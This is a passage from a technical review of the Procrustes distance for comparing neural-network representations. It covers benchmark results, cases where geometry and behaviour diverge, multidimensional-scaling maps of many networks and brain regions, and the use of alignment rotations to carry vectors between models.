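The high correlations on the layer-depth benchmark are also less impressive than they look. Probing accuracy depends strongly on depth and only weakly on the seed, so a measure can do well mainly by giving larger distances to layers that are further apart. A score that only counted the layers between two representations might also do well, but Ding and colleagues do not report such a baseline.

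Each set has only one reference. With 100 networks, the procedure uses only the 99 of 4,950 possible pairs that include the reference, so an unusual reference could affect the whole result. The bootstrap partly addresses this, because about 37% of its samples leave out the most accurate network and use a different reference. On HANS, all 12 layers share the same reference network and the same accuracy scores, so they don't provide 12 independent tests.

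Shared seeds also affect the layer-depth and component-deletion benchmarks. The 120 representations in the BERT layer-depth benchmark come from only ten networks, so p-values that treat them as independent are too small. Ding and colleagues acknowledged this and did not test whether the differences between measures on these two benchmarks were significant. On the BERT versions, Procrustes scored 0.010 to 0.015 below the leading measures, a difference that could therefore be due to chance.

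Accuracy differences also describe behaviour incompletely. Two classifiers that are each right on 80% of inputs have an accuracy difference of zero, but if they never make an error on the same input, they disagree on 40% of inputs. A measure that correctly places them far apart would score worse on this test. Later benchmarks also compare individual predictions.

Defining dissimilarity directly as a difference in behaviour would avoid the problem of validating a distance. Feng and colleagues did this in 2020, using differences in accuracy on a few probing tasks. Ding and colleagues object that a few tasks may miss important differences, and that a measure based on activations can draw attention to behaviour nobody has tested. The HANS networks illustrate the first objection, because their accuracy on ordinary sentences gave little sign of how much they differed.

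Another weakness of probing accuracy is that it measures what a classifier can extract from a representation, not what the network uses. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* separates the two by disabling parts of networks and measuring the effect on both probing accuracy and the network's own performance. All the measures it tests, including Procrustes, respond more to changes in what a linear classifier can extract than to changes in the network's performance. The high scores on the layer-depth and component-deletion benchmarks, which rely on probing accuracy, may therefore overstate how closely the Procrustes distance follows a network's behaviour.

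## Later tests, and cases where geometry and behaviour come apart

In the 2021 benchmarks, the Procrustes distance was seldom the best measure but never far behind it. In later tests, with many more measures and kinds of network, it usually ranked in the upper half but rarely first. Other researchers have looked for cases in which geometry is a poor guide to computation. Some networks have similar geometry but organise their neurons differently, and others do the same task equally well with different geometry.

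### The ReSi benchmark

The *ReSi* benchmark of Klabunde and colleagues compares 24 measures on 14 network architectures and seven datasets. Four of the architectures process graphs (such as scientific papers linked by citations), three process language and seven process images. Such a benchmark needs an independent standard of which networks are similar, and *ReSi* uses two. Grounding by prediction assumes that networks with different outputs have different representations. Grounding by design assumes that networks trained in the same way are more alike than networks trained differently, and that neighbouring layers are more alike than distant ones.

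| Test | Grounding | What the researchers compare | Expected pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Prediction | Ten networks that differ only in seed | Distance grows with the gap in accuracy |
| Output difference | Prediction | The same ten networks | Distance grows with the difference in individual predictions |
| Label randomisation | Design | Groups trained with different shares of random labels | Smaller distances within groups |
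| Shortcuts | Design | Groups trained with more or less reliable clues to the label | Smaller distances within groups |
| Augmentation | Design | Groups trained on more or less distorted inputs | Smaller distances within groups |
| Layer order | Design | Layers of one network | Distance grows with the number of layers between |

The accuracy test resembles Ding and colleagues' procedure but uses all 45 pairs of the ten networks instead of comparing each network with a single reference. The tests with groups use five networks per group. Their score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every pair from the same group is closer than every pair from different groups. Random guessing would score about 0.29 with three groups and 0.44 with two.

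Procrustes ranked in the top half of the 24 measures for language, images and graphs, but no measure was best for all three. Linear CKA came first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which compares each input's ten nearest neighbours in the two networks, was best for images. Measures based on neighbours also did well on graphs.

The table gives the Procrustes scores for one network and dataset in each domain: GraphSAGE on a graph of Flickr images, BERT on SST-2, and ResNet-18 on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs. Higher scores are better, and the number in brackets is Procrustes's rank among the 24 measures. The first two rows and the last row contain Spearman correlations.

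| Test | Graphs | Language | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 0.28 (7th) | −0.14 (16th) | 0.21 (5th) |
| Output difference | 0.63 (1st) | 0.40 (10th) | 0.24 (6th) |
| Label randomisation | 0.43 (14th) | 0.49 (9th) | 0.72 (17th) |
| Shortcuts | 1.00 (1st) | 0.43 (9th) | 1.00 (1st) |
| Augmentation | 0.76 (9th) | 0.52 (5th) | 0.71 (10th) |
| Layer order | 0.98 (8th) | 0.99 (2nd) | 0.55 (6th) |

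Linear CKA scores higher than Procrustes in ten of these 18 cases and lower in six.

Label randomisation gives the weakest results, but the test is questionable. In the graph version, each seed produces a new set of random labels, so two networks in the same group memorise different labels and there is little reason to expect them to develop the same geometry. Measures that reduce each network to one number do better on this test. One such measure, which compares how evenly the activations spread over a sphere, scores 0.90, against 0.43 for Procrustes. It can detect that two networks have both memorised random labels even when their representations don't match input by input.

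The results also support the earlier objection that accuracy is a crude measure of behaviour. Across the ten combinations of graph network and dataset, the Procrustes distance has an average correlation of 0.02 with differences in accuracy and 0.26 with differences in predicted probabilities. However, the second correlation ranges from −0.15 to 0.70, so a researcher could not rely on it for any one architecture. The benchmark overstates the statistical significance of its results because the 45 pairs come from only ten networks.

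*ReSi* also includes the size-and-shape distance, which keeps the scale of the representations, and this makes a large difference. For GraphSAGE, keeping the scale changes the correlation with output differences from 0.63 to −0.18. For BERT, it raises the label randomisation score from 0.49 to 0.86. The size of the activations therefore carries information about some kinds of training but obscures differences in prediction, so neither keeping nor removing the scale is right for every question.

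All the tests except layer order use only the last hidden layer. Klabunde and colleagues dropped some training groups after finding that their accuracies overlapped. This makes the remaining groups a fairer test of whether a measure can detect a real difference, but it leaves out the subtle differences researchers might most want to find.

### Other comparisons since 2025

Another test checks whether a measure can separate families of models. Its score, d-prime, is the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between families, in standard deviations. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Procrustes scored 2.96, between the scores of linear regression and soft matching, which compares individual neurons. Measures that allow fewer transformations tended to separate the families better. They are not necessarily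 better guides to behaviour, because families can differ in ways that don't affect what the models do.

The choice of measure may matter little when the differences are obvious. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) compares RSA, linear CKA and Procrustes on 27 audio representations. For Procrustes, it first reduces them to the same number of components. The three measures put the representations in much the same order. When the study excluded the controls and kept only the 16 trained and spectral representations, agreement fell markedly, and CKA changed the positions of individual models the most. Much of the original agreement came from the large gap between trained models and controls. Researchers who report agreement between measures should therefore check whether it holds among the models of interest.

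In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) made 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image networks. They fitted an orthogonal map, an orthogonal map with rescaling, and an affine map (any linear map plus a constant) from one layer to another. They scored each map by R², the share of variance explained, and kept the lower of the scores in the two directions. For centred activations and the exact best orthogonal map with rescaling, R² is the square of the Procrustes cosine.

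Affine maps always scored highest and purely orthogonal maps lowest, as the mathematics requires. Among fully connected networks, the score for orthogonal maps with rescaling predicted 94% of the variation in CKA and 91% of the variation in RSA. The bounds given earlier allow CKA and the Procrustes cosine to differ enormously, but the differences in these networks were nowhere near that large. The scores are approximations because Almudévar and Ortega trained the maps with a penalty for departing from orthogonality instead of using the singular value decomposition. The study includes no Transformers and no comparisons between different types of network.

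CKA and Procrustes differ more clearly when one direction dominates. *Geometric Stability* deletes the largest principal component from synthetic data whose component strengths fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. CKA drops from 1 to 0.27, and the paper reports that Procrustes responds similarly. But by the formulas in the earlier sections, the Procrustes cosine should fall only to about 0.63, because the deleted component holds 61% of the variance but 92% of the sum of squared variances, which CKA depends on.

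### Similar geometry with differently organised neurons

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, changed how a task is divided among neurons while leaving the geometry of the inputs almost unchanged. They trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. In half of the networks, an extra training term made the activations of neurons that responded most to the same digit more similar. These networks developed clusters of neurons specialised for a single digit, such as 3, while neurons in the ordinary networks responded to several digits.

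The researchers measured this organisation by treating each neuron as a point whose position depends on its responses to the inputs. They compared the shapes of two clouds of neurons with the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which matches points in one cloud to points in the other so that the distances between points are preserved as closely as possible. The table gives averages over 20 seeds, with similarities measured relative to ordinary networks.

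| Quantity | Ordinary networks | Clustered networks |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Similarity of neuron organisation | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

This experiment tested Procrustes itself. The difference between 0.950 and 0.941 was not statistically significant, but that does not prove the geometry was identical. In a separate series with increasingly strong clustering, the Procrustes score fell from 1 to 0.981 at the strength used in the table and to 0.925 at five times that strength. The measure of neuron organisation fell much further, to 0.284.

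The evidence that the networks behave differently is weaker than the evidence that they are organised differently. The gap on blurred digits was significant only when the researchers averaged over the heavier levels of blur, not at any single level. Their analysis of which neurons contributed to each answer gave clearer results, with the clustered networks using sets of neurons that overlapped less between digits.

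Procrustes predictably misses this reorganisation, since it also missed the loss of AlexNet's edge detectors in the earlier example. Bertram and colleagues tested eight standard measures, none of which matches individual neurons, so their results don't show whether soft matching would have detected the clusters.

They also compared small groups of neurons with the full populations in recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex. When they chose the most informative 5% of neurons, Procrustes and the other measures came close to their maximum scores. One can therefore infer little from a high score about what the remaining 95% do. But the recordings contained 1,139 neurons in the retina and 630 in the cortex, and the time-averaged responses covered only 48 combinations of pattern and direction. The Procrustes score tends to be high with so few inputs, so the 5% figure may not hold for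 a larger set of stimuli.

The same limitation affects work on subsets of neurons in artificial networks. *Geometric Stability* repeatedly splits one network's neurons into random halves and calculates how well the distances between inputs in one half predict those in the other. In one demonstration, rotating a representation onto its principal components reduced this agreement from 0.903 to almost zero. The Procrustes distance between the original and the rotated copy is zero by definition. A researcher who used or deleted only some neurons would get very different results from the two versions.

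### Similar behaviour with different geometry

In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained thousands of recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step while carrying information forward, on tasks common in neuroscience. The geometry of the activations depended strongly on the architecture, but the underlying dynamics were often much the same, including the fixed points (states where the network can settle) and the transitions between them. Their warning was about measures such as CCA, and they did not test Procrustes, but it applies to Procrustes too. CCA is unaffected by every rotation and many other changes, so two networks that differ under CCA must also have a nonzero Procrustes distance.

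Almudévar and Ortega tested how geometry relates to behaviour on a larger scale using stitching, which passes one network's activations through a fitted map into the later layers of another network. The score is the resulting accuracy divided by the second network's normal accuracy. As the R² of orthogonal maps approached 1, the chance that this score exceeded 0.95 also approached 1, but many pairs with low R² exceeded 0.95 too. Close agreement in geometry was therefore sufficient but not necessary for similar performance in these networks.

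The asymmetry arises because a task uses only part of a representation. Two networks that recognise animals might retain different amounts of information about the background and still give the same answers. The effect also depends on how detailed the task is. When Almudévar and Ortega replaced 100 object classes with 20 broader ones for the same networks, the stitching scores were almost always at least as high, because a network that confuses two kinds of fish can still correctly classify both as fish.

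*Geometric Stability* compares ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 by ordinary gradient descent and by sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights whose near neighbours also give a low loss. Average accuracy stayed between 77.0% and 78.1%, but CKA between the ordinary and sharpness-aware networks was only 0.77. The low CKA may mostly reflect the variation between any two training runs, because it was nearly the same at the method's mildest setting and at one 20 times stronger. The paper does not report Procrustes scores for this experiment.

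When a representation is curved, its Procrustes distance to another can be large even if distances measured along the two surfaces are identical. *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) gives the example of a flat sheet and the same sheet rolled up like a Swiss roll, which no rotation can flatten. Conversely, two surfaces can lie close together in space but have different distances along them. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino propose a metric that compares how each network stretches small neighbourhoods of the inputs. It suits questions about how a network transforms its inputs locally, whereas a linear readout depends on the straight-line geometry that Procrustes measures.

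### When the inputs have a symmetry

*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives the clearest example of equal performance with different geometry. Four neurons encode a direction on a circle, and their preferred directions are spaced 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative.

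Turning all four preferred directions by the same angle φ gives an equally good code for any task that treats all directions alike, such as reconstructing the input, but it doesn't rotate the activations. If φ is 0, north, east, south and west each activate a single neuron. If φ is 45 degrees, each activates two neurons with strength 0.71, and neighbouring directions share a neuron. The dot product between the responses to north and east rises from 0 to 0.5.

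Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth tested CKA, not Procrustes. Their argument extends to Procrustes because the two codes have different Gram matrices, so no rotation can align them exactly. For the codes with φ = 0 and φ = 45 degrees, the scores after centring are:

| Inputs | Procrustes cosine | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| North, east, south and west | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| All directions on the circle | 0.85 | 0.94 |

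Testing only four directions therefore does not fully explain the difference, although the choice of inputs affects its size. Over the whole circle, the difference is larger for Procrustes than for CKA because the codes differ in a relatively weak component of the activity.

The researchers found the same effect in trained networks. They trained 1,000 small networks to reconstruct one handwritten Japanese character at 180 different angles, and the neurons' preferred angles ended up roughly evenly spaced. Among networks with 15 active neurons, CKA fell steadily as the difference in φ increased (correlation −0.91), but reconstruction error had no clear relationship with φ (correlation 0.03). Two networks could therefore do the task equally well and still have a low CKA score because their neurons happened to settle at different angles.

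The effect weakens quickly when more neurons cover the circle. With neurons like those in the four-neuron example, the variation in the normalised dot products shrinks roughly with the square of the number of neurons. But training can undo this. In one simulation, 15 neurons gradually lined up along only four directions, and the geometry continued to drift. A penalty on activity had a similar result because it silenced all but four neurons.

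The evidence is more limited for large image models. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth showed that, in three pretrained models including ResNet-18, CKA varies with the starting angle of a set of rotated photographs, but they did not show that the differences are irrelevant to the models' tasks. Many photographs have a natural upright position, so angles are not all equivalent for object recognition.

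### What the distance still shows about readouts

The two codes for direction are equivalent only for tasks that respect the symmetry. Suppose the task is to separate north and south from east and west. When φ is 0, a linear readout can do this with weights of 1, −1, 1 and −1 on the four neurons. When φ is 45 degrees, no linear readout can do it, because each neuron responds equally to one direction from each pair. The readout's outputs for north and south therefore always add up to the same total as its outputs for east and west. The Procrustes distance correctly reflects that the second code has lost something a linear readout could use.

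The main reply to these cases is that the distance limits how far matching linear readouts can differ, and this guarantee holds in all of them. It does not cover which neurons perform the computation, what later nonlinear layers can recover, or which parts of the representation a particular task needs. Bertram and colleagues accept this reply, noting that the link between these measures and linear readouts was already known and that the measures were never meant to show that two networks use the same circuits.

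The reply makes the distance easier to defend but narrows the conclusions it can support. In particular, a large distance is weak evidence that two networks behave differently on a given task.

### What to add to a Procrustes comparison

The most direct addition is a behavioural test, in which a researcher feeds the rotated activations YQ into the later layers of the first network, after restoring that network's mean and scale, and measures how much its accuracy falls. This shows whether the remaining difference affects the layers that use the representation. Almudévar and Ortega found that stitching networks together often works well in one direction and poorly in the other, so the researcher should repeat the test with the networks exchanged. Comparing individual predictions is also worthwhile, including predictions on altered inputs such as blurred images.

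A second similarity measure is most informative if it ignores different transformations than the Procrustes distance does. CKA adds relatively little, since it also ignores rotations and often tracks the Procrustes score closely. The table lists some alternatives.

| Question | Measure to add |
|---|---|
| Do individual neurons correspond? | Permutation or soft matching distance |
| Does each input have the same nearest neighbours? | Jaccard similarity |
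| Do the networks hold the same linear information at different strengths? | CCA, or regression in both directions |
| Do the activations differ in overall size? | Size-and-shape distance |

Disagreement between measures can be useful. For example, a small Procrustes distance with a large soft matching distance would suggest the kind of reorganisation that Bertram and colleagues produced. Each measure needs its own baseline from shuffled inputs.

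A comparison should use inputs for which the competing explanations predict different results. The shortcut test in *ReSi* is a good example. A coloured dot on each training image indicated its label with varying reliability. For the comparison, Klabunde and colleagues used images with randomly coloured dots, so a network that relied on the dot would respond differently from one that relied on the object. The Procrustes distance separated the groups of networks perfectly in the ResNet-18 example. If every dot had matched its label, the networks could have looked similar despite relying on different features, as in the earlier example of hair and eyes.

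A similar precaution applies when the inputs have a known symmetry. If they are evenly spaced rotations of an image, the researcher can shift the rows of Y one step at a time, solve for Q after each shift and keep the smallest distance. With eight directions on the circle instead of four, a shift of one row makes the codes with φ = 0 and φ = 45 degrees identical. The smallest distance is still a metric, by the proof given earlier. But minimizing over shifts also removes the difference that prevented one of the codes from separating north and south from east and west, so it is appropriate only when all directions are equivalent for the task.

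## Comparing many networks at once

A researcher comparing hundreds of networks can ask whether they fall into groups, or whether a network's position among the others predicts its accuracy. Williams and colleagues designed their metrics for such comparisons and tried them on mouse brain regions and a large collection of image networks.

### From distances to coordinates

The procedure for K networks has five steps:

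1. Feed the same inputs to every network and prepare all the activation matrices in the same way.
2. Compute the angular Procrustes distance θ_ij for each of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs.
3. Check that the distances satisfy the triangle inequality, up to rounding. A violation points to a bug or to inconsistent preparation, such as a separate PCA for each pair.
4. Give each network a point z_i in a flat space of L dimensions, so that the straight-line distances between points match the Procrustes distances as closely as possible.
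5. Use the coordinates of the points for plots, clustering or regression.

Step 4 is multidimensional scaling (MDS). The version that Williams and colleagues use looks for the points that minimise the stress,

stress = Σ (θ_ij − ||z_i − z_j||)², summed over all pairs.

The algorithm starts from an arbitrary arrangement and moves the points repeatedly, never increasing the stress. Different starting arrangements can lead to different results.

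Hierarchical clustering and nearest-neighbour methods can work directly from the table of distances. Most other standard tools, including linear regression and PCA, need coordinates.

### Clustering and search with a true metric

The triangle inequality limits how badly a simple clustering method can perform. The method takes any network as the first centre, then repeatedly adds the network furthest from the existing centres until there are k of them. Let r be the largest distance between a network and its nearest centre. That network and the k centres are all at least r apart. Any division into k clusters must put two of these k + 1 networks together, and by the triangle inequality at least one of the two must be r/2 or more from its cluster's centre. So no choice of k centres can reduce the largest distance below r/2, half the largest distance this method gives. With squared distances,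 the guarantee weakens from a factor of two to a factor of four.

The triangle inequality saves computation in nearest-neighbour search. If a new network is 80 degrees from a reference network and a stored network is 20 degrees from that reference, the new and stored networks must be at least 60 degrees apart. A search that has already found a neighbour at 50 degrees can skip the stored network without solving for another rotation.

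The same shortcut can give wrong answers with 1 − cosine. In the earlier example of three networks, the distance is 1 between the shape-only and brightness-only networks, and 0.29 between the brightness-only network and the one that responds to both. The shortcut implies that the shape-only network is at least 0.71 from the network that responds to both, but the distance is actually 0.29. A search that already had a candidate at distance 0.5 would therefore discard the true nearest neighbour.

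The saving disappears if all the networks are about equally far apart. If every distance is between 70 and 90 degrees, the shortcut's lower bound on the distance between two networks is at most 20 degrees, which is too low for the search to skip any network.

### Two large datasets

The brain recordings came from the Allen Brain Observatory, a public collection. The mice watched a film clip ten times, and Williams and colleagues averaged the responses over the repeats. The team drew 2,000 image networks at random from the 423,624 designs in NAS-Bench-101. They recorded five layers of each network and used the convolutional metric that rotates only the channels.

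| | Mouse brain | Image networks |
|---|---|---|
| Compared | 48 regions | 2,000 networks at five layers |
| Inputs | 1,600 film frames | CIFAR-10 test photographs |
| Columns | 100 principal components | 128 to 512 channels |
| Pairs | 1,128 | 1,999,000 per layer |
| Pairs that violate the triangle inequality under 1 − cosine | 17 of 1,128 | 10,128 of 100,000 sampled, in the first layer |

(The paper gives the number of test photographs as 10⁵ in one place and 10⁴ in another. CIFAR-10 has 10,000.)

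Williams and colleagues describe the score in the last row as one minus the mean canonical correlation with full regularisation. Full regularisation removes the whitening step, so the score is one minus the Procrustes cosine. RSA with rank correlation also violated the inequality, for 14 of the 1,128 brain pairs. Taking the arccosine of either score removes all the violations.

Violations were more common among the image networks partly because each pair had 1,998 possible intermediates, compared with 46 for each pair of brain regions. A pair counts as a violation if the total distance through any one intermediate is shorter than the direct distance. The networks' similarity also matters because, for nearby networks, 1 − cosine behaves like a squared distance. By Pythagoras's theorem, a violation then occurs roughly when the angle at the intermediate network exceeds 90 degrees.

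Williams and colleagues tested whether the choice of score affects later results by clustering the brain regions once with the angle and once with 1 − cosine. The two trees were about 85% similar. Violations of the triangle inequality may not be responsible for the difference. Taking the arccosine changes the spacing of the distances but not their order, and the team's clustering rule, Ward's method, depends on the spacing. Single linkage, which depends only on order, would have produced the same branches from both scores. Ward's method also assumes Euclidean distances, so applying it to Procrustes distances is a heuristic.

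### Why a flat map distorts the distances

Even when Procrustes distances satisfy the triangle inequality, they may not fit into a flat space of any dimension. Suppose one network has a single brightness neuron and another has a single shape neuron. A third has both neurons, equally strong, and a fourth has one neuron that adds brightness and shape together. The third and fourth networks are each 45 degrees from both of the first two, which are 90 degrees apart. In a flat space, only the midpoint between the first two is 45 degrees from both, so the third and fourth would have to coincide, but they are actually 45 degrees apart.

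| Pair | Procrustes distance | Best flat arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness only and shape only | 90° | 85.2° |
| A single-feature network and a mixed network | 45° | 47.7° |
| The two mixed networks | 45° | 42.6° |

Adding dimensions does not improve this arrangement, which distorts every distance by about 6%.

Williams and colleagues measure distortion as the ratio of the true distance to the embedded distance, or its inverse, whichever is larger. Distortion was severe in two dimensions but fell quickly as they added more, and about 20 were enough for a good embedding. With enough dimensions, 95% of distances were within roughly 5% of the true value for the brain data and 10% for the image networks.

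They therefore recommend running MDS in 20 dimensions, then projecting onto two with PCA for plotting. For the brain data, the resulting plot differed qualitatively from one made by running MDS directly in two dimensions. Projection can shorten distances but not lengthen them, so points far apart on the plot are also far apart in the 20-dimensional embedding, though points that look close may be far apart in the dimensions not shown. Running MDS directly in two dimensions can make distances too short or too long, because it positions the points as a compromise among all the distances.

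Equally spaced networks are the hardest to plot, because a flat space of L dimensions can hold at most L + 1 points at equal distances. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compares 50 models, using disagreement between their predictions as the distance. The distances were nearly equal, and a three-dimensional MDS plot had a normalised stress of 0.27, meaning the plotted distances were typically off by about 27%. Fifty exactly equidistant networks would need 49 dimensions, and the best two-dimensional projection would show only 4% of the variance. Plots should therefore include the share of the variance that their axes capture.

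### What the coordinates predicted

In the projected map of the mouse brain, the first axis separated regions of the cortex from regions below it, and different layers of the same cortical area lay close together. The distances were computed without anatomical information, so this structure comes from the responses to the film.

Williams and colleagues then used the 20 coordinates to predict each region's place in an anatomical hierarchy, which other researchers had derived from the connections between regions. They used kernel ridge regression, which fits a smooth curved function, and repeated the fit on 100 different MDS embeddings. They analyzed 29 regions after excluding two with extreme hierarchy scores. The fit was good, but they do not report testing it on held-out regions. With so few regions and such a light penalty on complexity, this kind of regression could fit even random scores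 closely, so the result is weak evidence that the coordinates would predict a new region's position.

The test on image networks is stronger. Williams and colleagues fitted regressions on 80% of the networks, used 10% to choose the settings and tested the regressions on the remaining 10%. The coordinates predicted a network's accuracy on test photographs moderately well, even when they came from early layers. This is surprising for the first layer, whose design is the same in all 2,000 networks. Williams and colleagues think the first layers differ because the later layers influence how the first layer's weights change during training.

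They also compared the maps of the five layers. MDS coordinates, like activations, can be rotated freely, so they aligned the five maps with a Procrustes rotation, using one row per network instead of one row per input. Networks that were close together at one layer tended to be close at the others too.

### A network's layers as a path

The same geometry applies within a single network if each layer is a point. The layers then form a path from the input to the output. For X and Y with norm 1 at angle θ, the shortest route between them is

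γ(t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) X + sin(tθ) YQ] / sin θ, with t running from 0 to 1,

where Q is the alignment rotation. Every point on this route is itself an activation matrix. When Q is not unique, there may be several shortest routes. In the four-network example above, the two mixed networks are the midpoints of two different shortest routes from brightness only to shape only.

Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022) studied such paths in image networks in *Neural Networks as Paths Through the Space of Representations*, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Each path began at the raw pixels and ended at the correct labels, written as a matrix with one column per class. Their main results use the arccosine of linear CKA as the distance, and they repeated the analysis with two Procrustes distances.

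Under every distance that Lange and colleagues tried, the networks took long, indirect paths. Successive steps met at angles close to 90 degrees, whereas steps along a straight line would meet at 180. The angles began slightly above 90 degrees and moved closer to 90 during training, although Lange and colleagues had expected training to straighten the path. They also split each step into progress towards the labels and sideways movement, at right angles to that progress. On average, 0.1 radians of progress came with about 0.3 radians of sideways movement, so a typical step was about 72 degrees off the direction of the labels. Deeper networks took smaller steps, and at a given depth, wider networks moved sideways less.

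The detours do not necessarily mean that the networks are inefficient. A single layer may be unable to move its representation straight towards the labels, because the space of possible representations usually has more dimensions than the layer has parameters. The distance may also be a poor measure of how hard a change is to compute, because it is the same in both directions, whereas a function can be much easier to compute than its inverse.

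### Tracking a change in training

He, Williams and Harvey (2026), in *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, used the procedure to study data augmentation, the practice of distorting training images to make a network more robust. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with different kinds and amounts of distortion, then computed angular Procrustes distances between the networks' representations of 10,000 undistorted photographs. They ran MDS on these distances in 200 dimensions and projected the result with PCA.

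The networks lay along a smooth curve, ordered by the strength of the added noise. Without the rotation, this order disappeared, even though all the networks in this test started from the same random seed. A shared seed therefore does not guarantee that neurons still correspond across networks after training. The researchers also rotated every network's activations onto those of the network trained without augmentation, then used the aligned activations to predict the noise strength. The predictions were accurate for networks left out of the fit.

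He and colleagues also compared the effect of augmentation with the effect of the seed. When they added noise to a patch of each image, augmentation had a larger effect than changing the seed above a noise level of about 0.2. Below that level, the two effects were about the same size.

Another experiment compared eight kinds of augmentation by the direction in which each moved the networks. The angles between these directions ranged from about 60 to 81 degrees. Combining the predictions of networks trained with two kinds of augmentation tended to improve accuracy more when the angle between the two directions was larger.

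The researchers treat angles below 90 degrees as a sign that two kinds of augmentation have related effects, because random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. But all the angles are measured at the same point, the network trained without augmentation, which comes from a single training run. If three training runs are equally far apart, they form a triangle with angles of about 60 degrees, even if the changes in training have nothing in common. Retraining without augmentation would provide a better baseline than 90 degrees.

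### Surveys of existing models

Recent surveys suggest that Procrustes distances reveal some structure in collections of models, but often less than other measures. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* covers 35 image models trained on the same data. RSA (d-prime 3.95) and linear CKA (3.91) separated model families better than Procrustes (2.96). The Procrustes similarities were fairly uniform across models, so clustering on them gave diffuse groups.

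The same study then combined several measures by network fusion, which turns each measure into a graph linking similar models and strengthens the links that the graphs share. The d-prime rose to 12.42, and the models trained without labels formed one cluster regardless of architecture. Part of this gain may come from the way fusion emphasises each model's nearest neighbours and weakens other links. Applying the same reweighting to a single measure would show how much combining the measures adds.

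For other collections, the choice of measure hardly matters. *The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025) compares 90 topic models, which are statistical models of text rather than neural networks. Across all 4,005 pairs, the Procrustes distance correlated at −0.99 with a similarity score based on Pearson correlation. Neuroscientists also use the approach to compare individual animals. *Quantifying Differences in Neural Population Activity With Shape Metrics* applies it to mice and monkeys in navigation, image-viewing and decision tasks.

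A survey can also miss the difference a researcher cares about. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) compares 26 image models on 200 stimuli that test binding, the ability to keep track of which features belong together. The Procrustes distance between two models had a correlation of only 0.144 with the difference in their binding accuracy (p = 0.125). Linear CKA did no better. With only 200 stimuli, chance similarity between wide layers is high, which could hide a real relationship.

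If the 325 pairs of models were independent, a correlation of 0.144 would have a p-value of about 0.01, but pairs that share a model are not independent. A suitable test shuffles the models' accuracies, recomputes the accuracy differences and checks how often the correlation is as large as the observed one.

### Computing cost and choice of inputs

The number of distances grows with the square of the number of networks. Comparing 2,000 networks at five layers takes almost 10 million distances, and doubling the number of networks would take about 40 million. Williams and colleagues report using 260 core-years in total, equivalent to running one processor core for 260 years. That figure includes pilot runs and experiments they left out of the paper, so each of the 10 million distances took at most 14 minutes of one core's time on average.

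Wider layers also take more computation to compare. After flattening their convolutional layers, He and colleagues kept at most 1,000 principal components, which preserved at least 75% of the variance. A representation that keeps 75% of its variance is 30 degrees from the original, so the discarded components could change the distances considerably.

A faster approach is to rotate every network onto one reference and compare the aligned matrices directly. This takes K − 1 rotations instead of K(K − 1)/2, and the aligned matrices already lie in a flat space, so MDS is unnecessary. The resulting distances are never smaller than the Procrustes distances, which use the best rotation for each pair, and they can be much larger for networks that differ greatly from the reference.

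Generalised Procrustes analysis replaces the single reference with an average. It rotates every network onto the current average, recomputes the average from the rotated matrices, and repeats until the average converges. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) applies this method to five language models. It worked well at the final layer, but in the middle layers the maps through the shared average had accuracies of only 0.26 to 0.40, against 0.56 to 0.67 for maps fitted to each pair separately. A shared average is therefore a poor substitute for pairwise distances when the networks have little structure in common.

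The map also depends on the inputs. The brain map is based on responses to one film clip, and a different film could rearrange the regions. The 1,600 frames are also far from independent, because Williams and colleagues smoothed the recordings over time with a standard deviation of 20 frames, which makes neighbouring rows nearly identical. For rapidly varying activity, this leaves the equivalent of only about 30 independent frames. If two regions had unrelated activity of this kind, spread equally over 100 components, their Procrustes cosine would still be about 0.9. Real recordings concentrate their variance in fewer components, which lowers this chance value, but the distances still need a baseline that preserves the smoothness. For example, one region's recording can be shifted in time instead of shuffling individual frames.

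A researcher can test how stable a map is by including several random samples of each item. If samples of the same item lie as far apart as samples of different items, they are too small for the map to be informative. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) draws ten random samples of neurons from each of ten brain regions and places all 100 on one map, using between 10 and 1,000 images and neurons. It uses kernel measures related to CKA, but the same check works for Procrustes distances.

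## Using the rotation to carry vectors between models

The alignment rotation Q can also map vectors from the second model into the first model's space. A researcher fits Q on examples that both models have processed, then applies it to the second model's vectors for new examples. A search engine could use this to compare one model's query vectors with the other model's document vectors without recomputing the document vectors.

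To carry a new activation vector from the second model to the first, the researcher subtracts the second model's mean, multiplies by Q and adds the first model's mean. In the worked example, where one network responds twice as strongly to brightness as to shape and the other does the reverse, both means are zero and Q turns (a, b) into (b, −a). Suppose a new photograph is both bright and angular, and each network's response is the sum of its responses to the two features. The second network produces (2, 1), which Q carries to (1, −2). The first network's own response is (2, −1), so the rotation puts each feature on the right neuron with the right sign but cannot correct the strengths. An unconstrained linear map can correct them by turning (a, b) into (2b, −a/2).

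An unconstrained linear map always fits the paired examples at least as well as a rotation, because every rotation is also a linear map, but either one can fit new vectors better.

### Translating words

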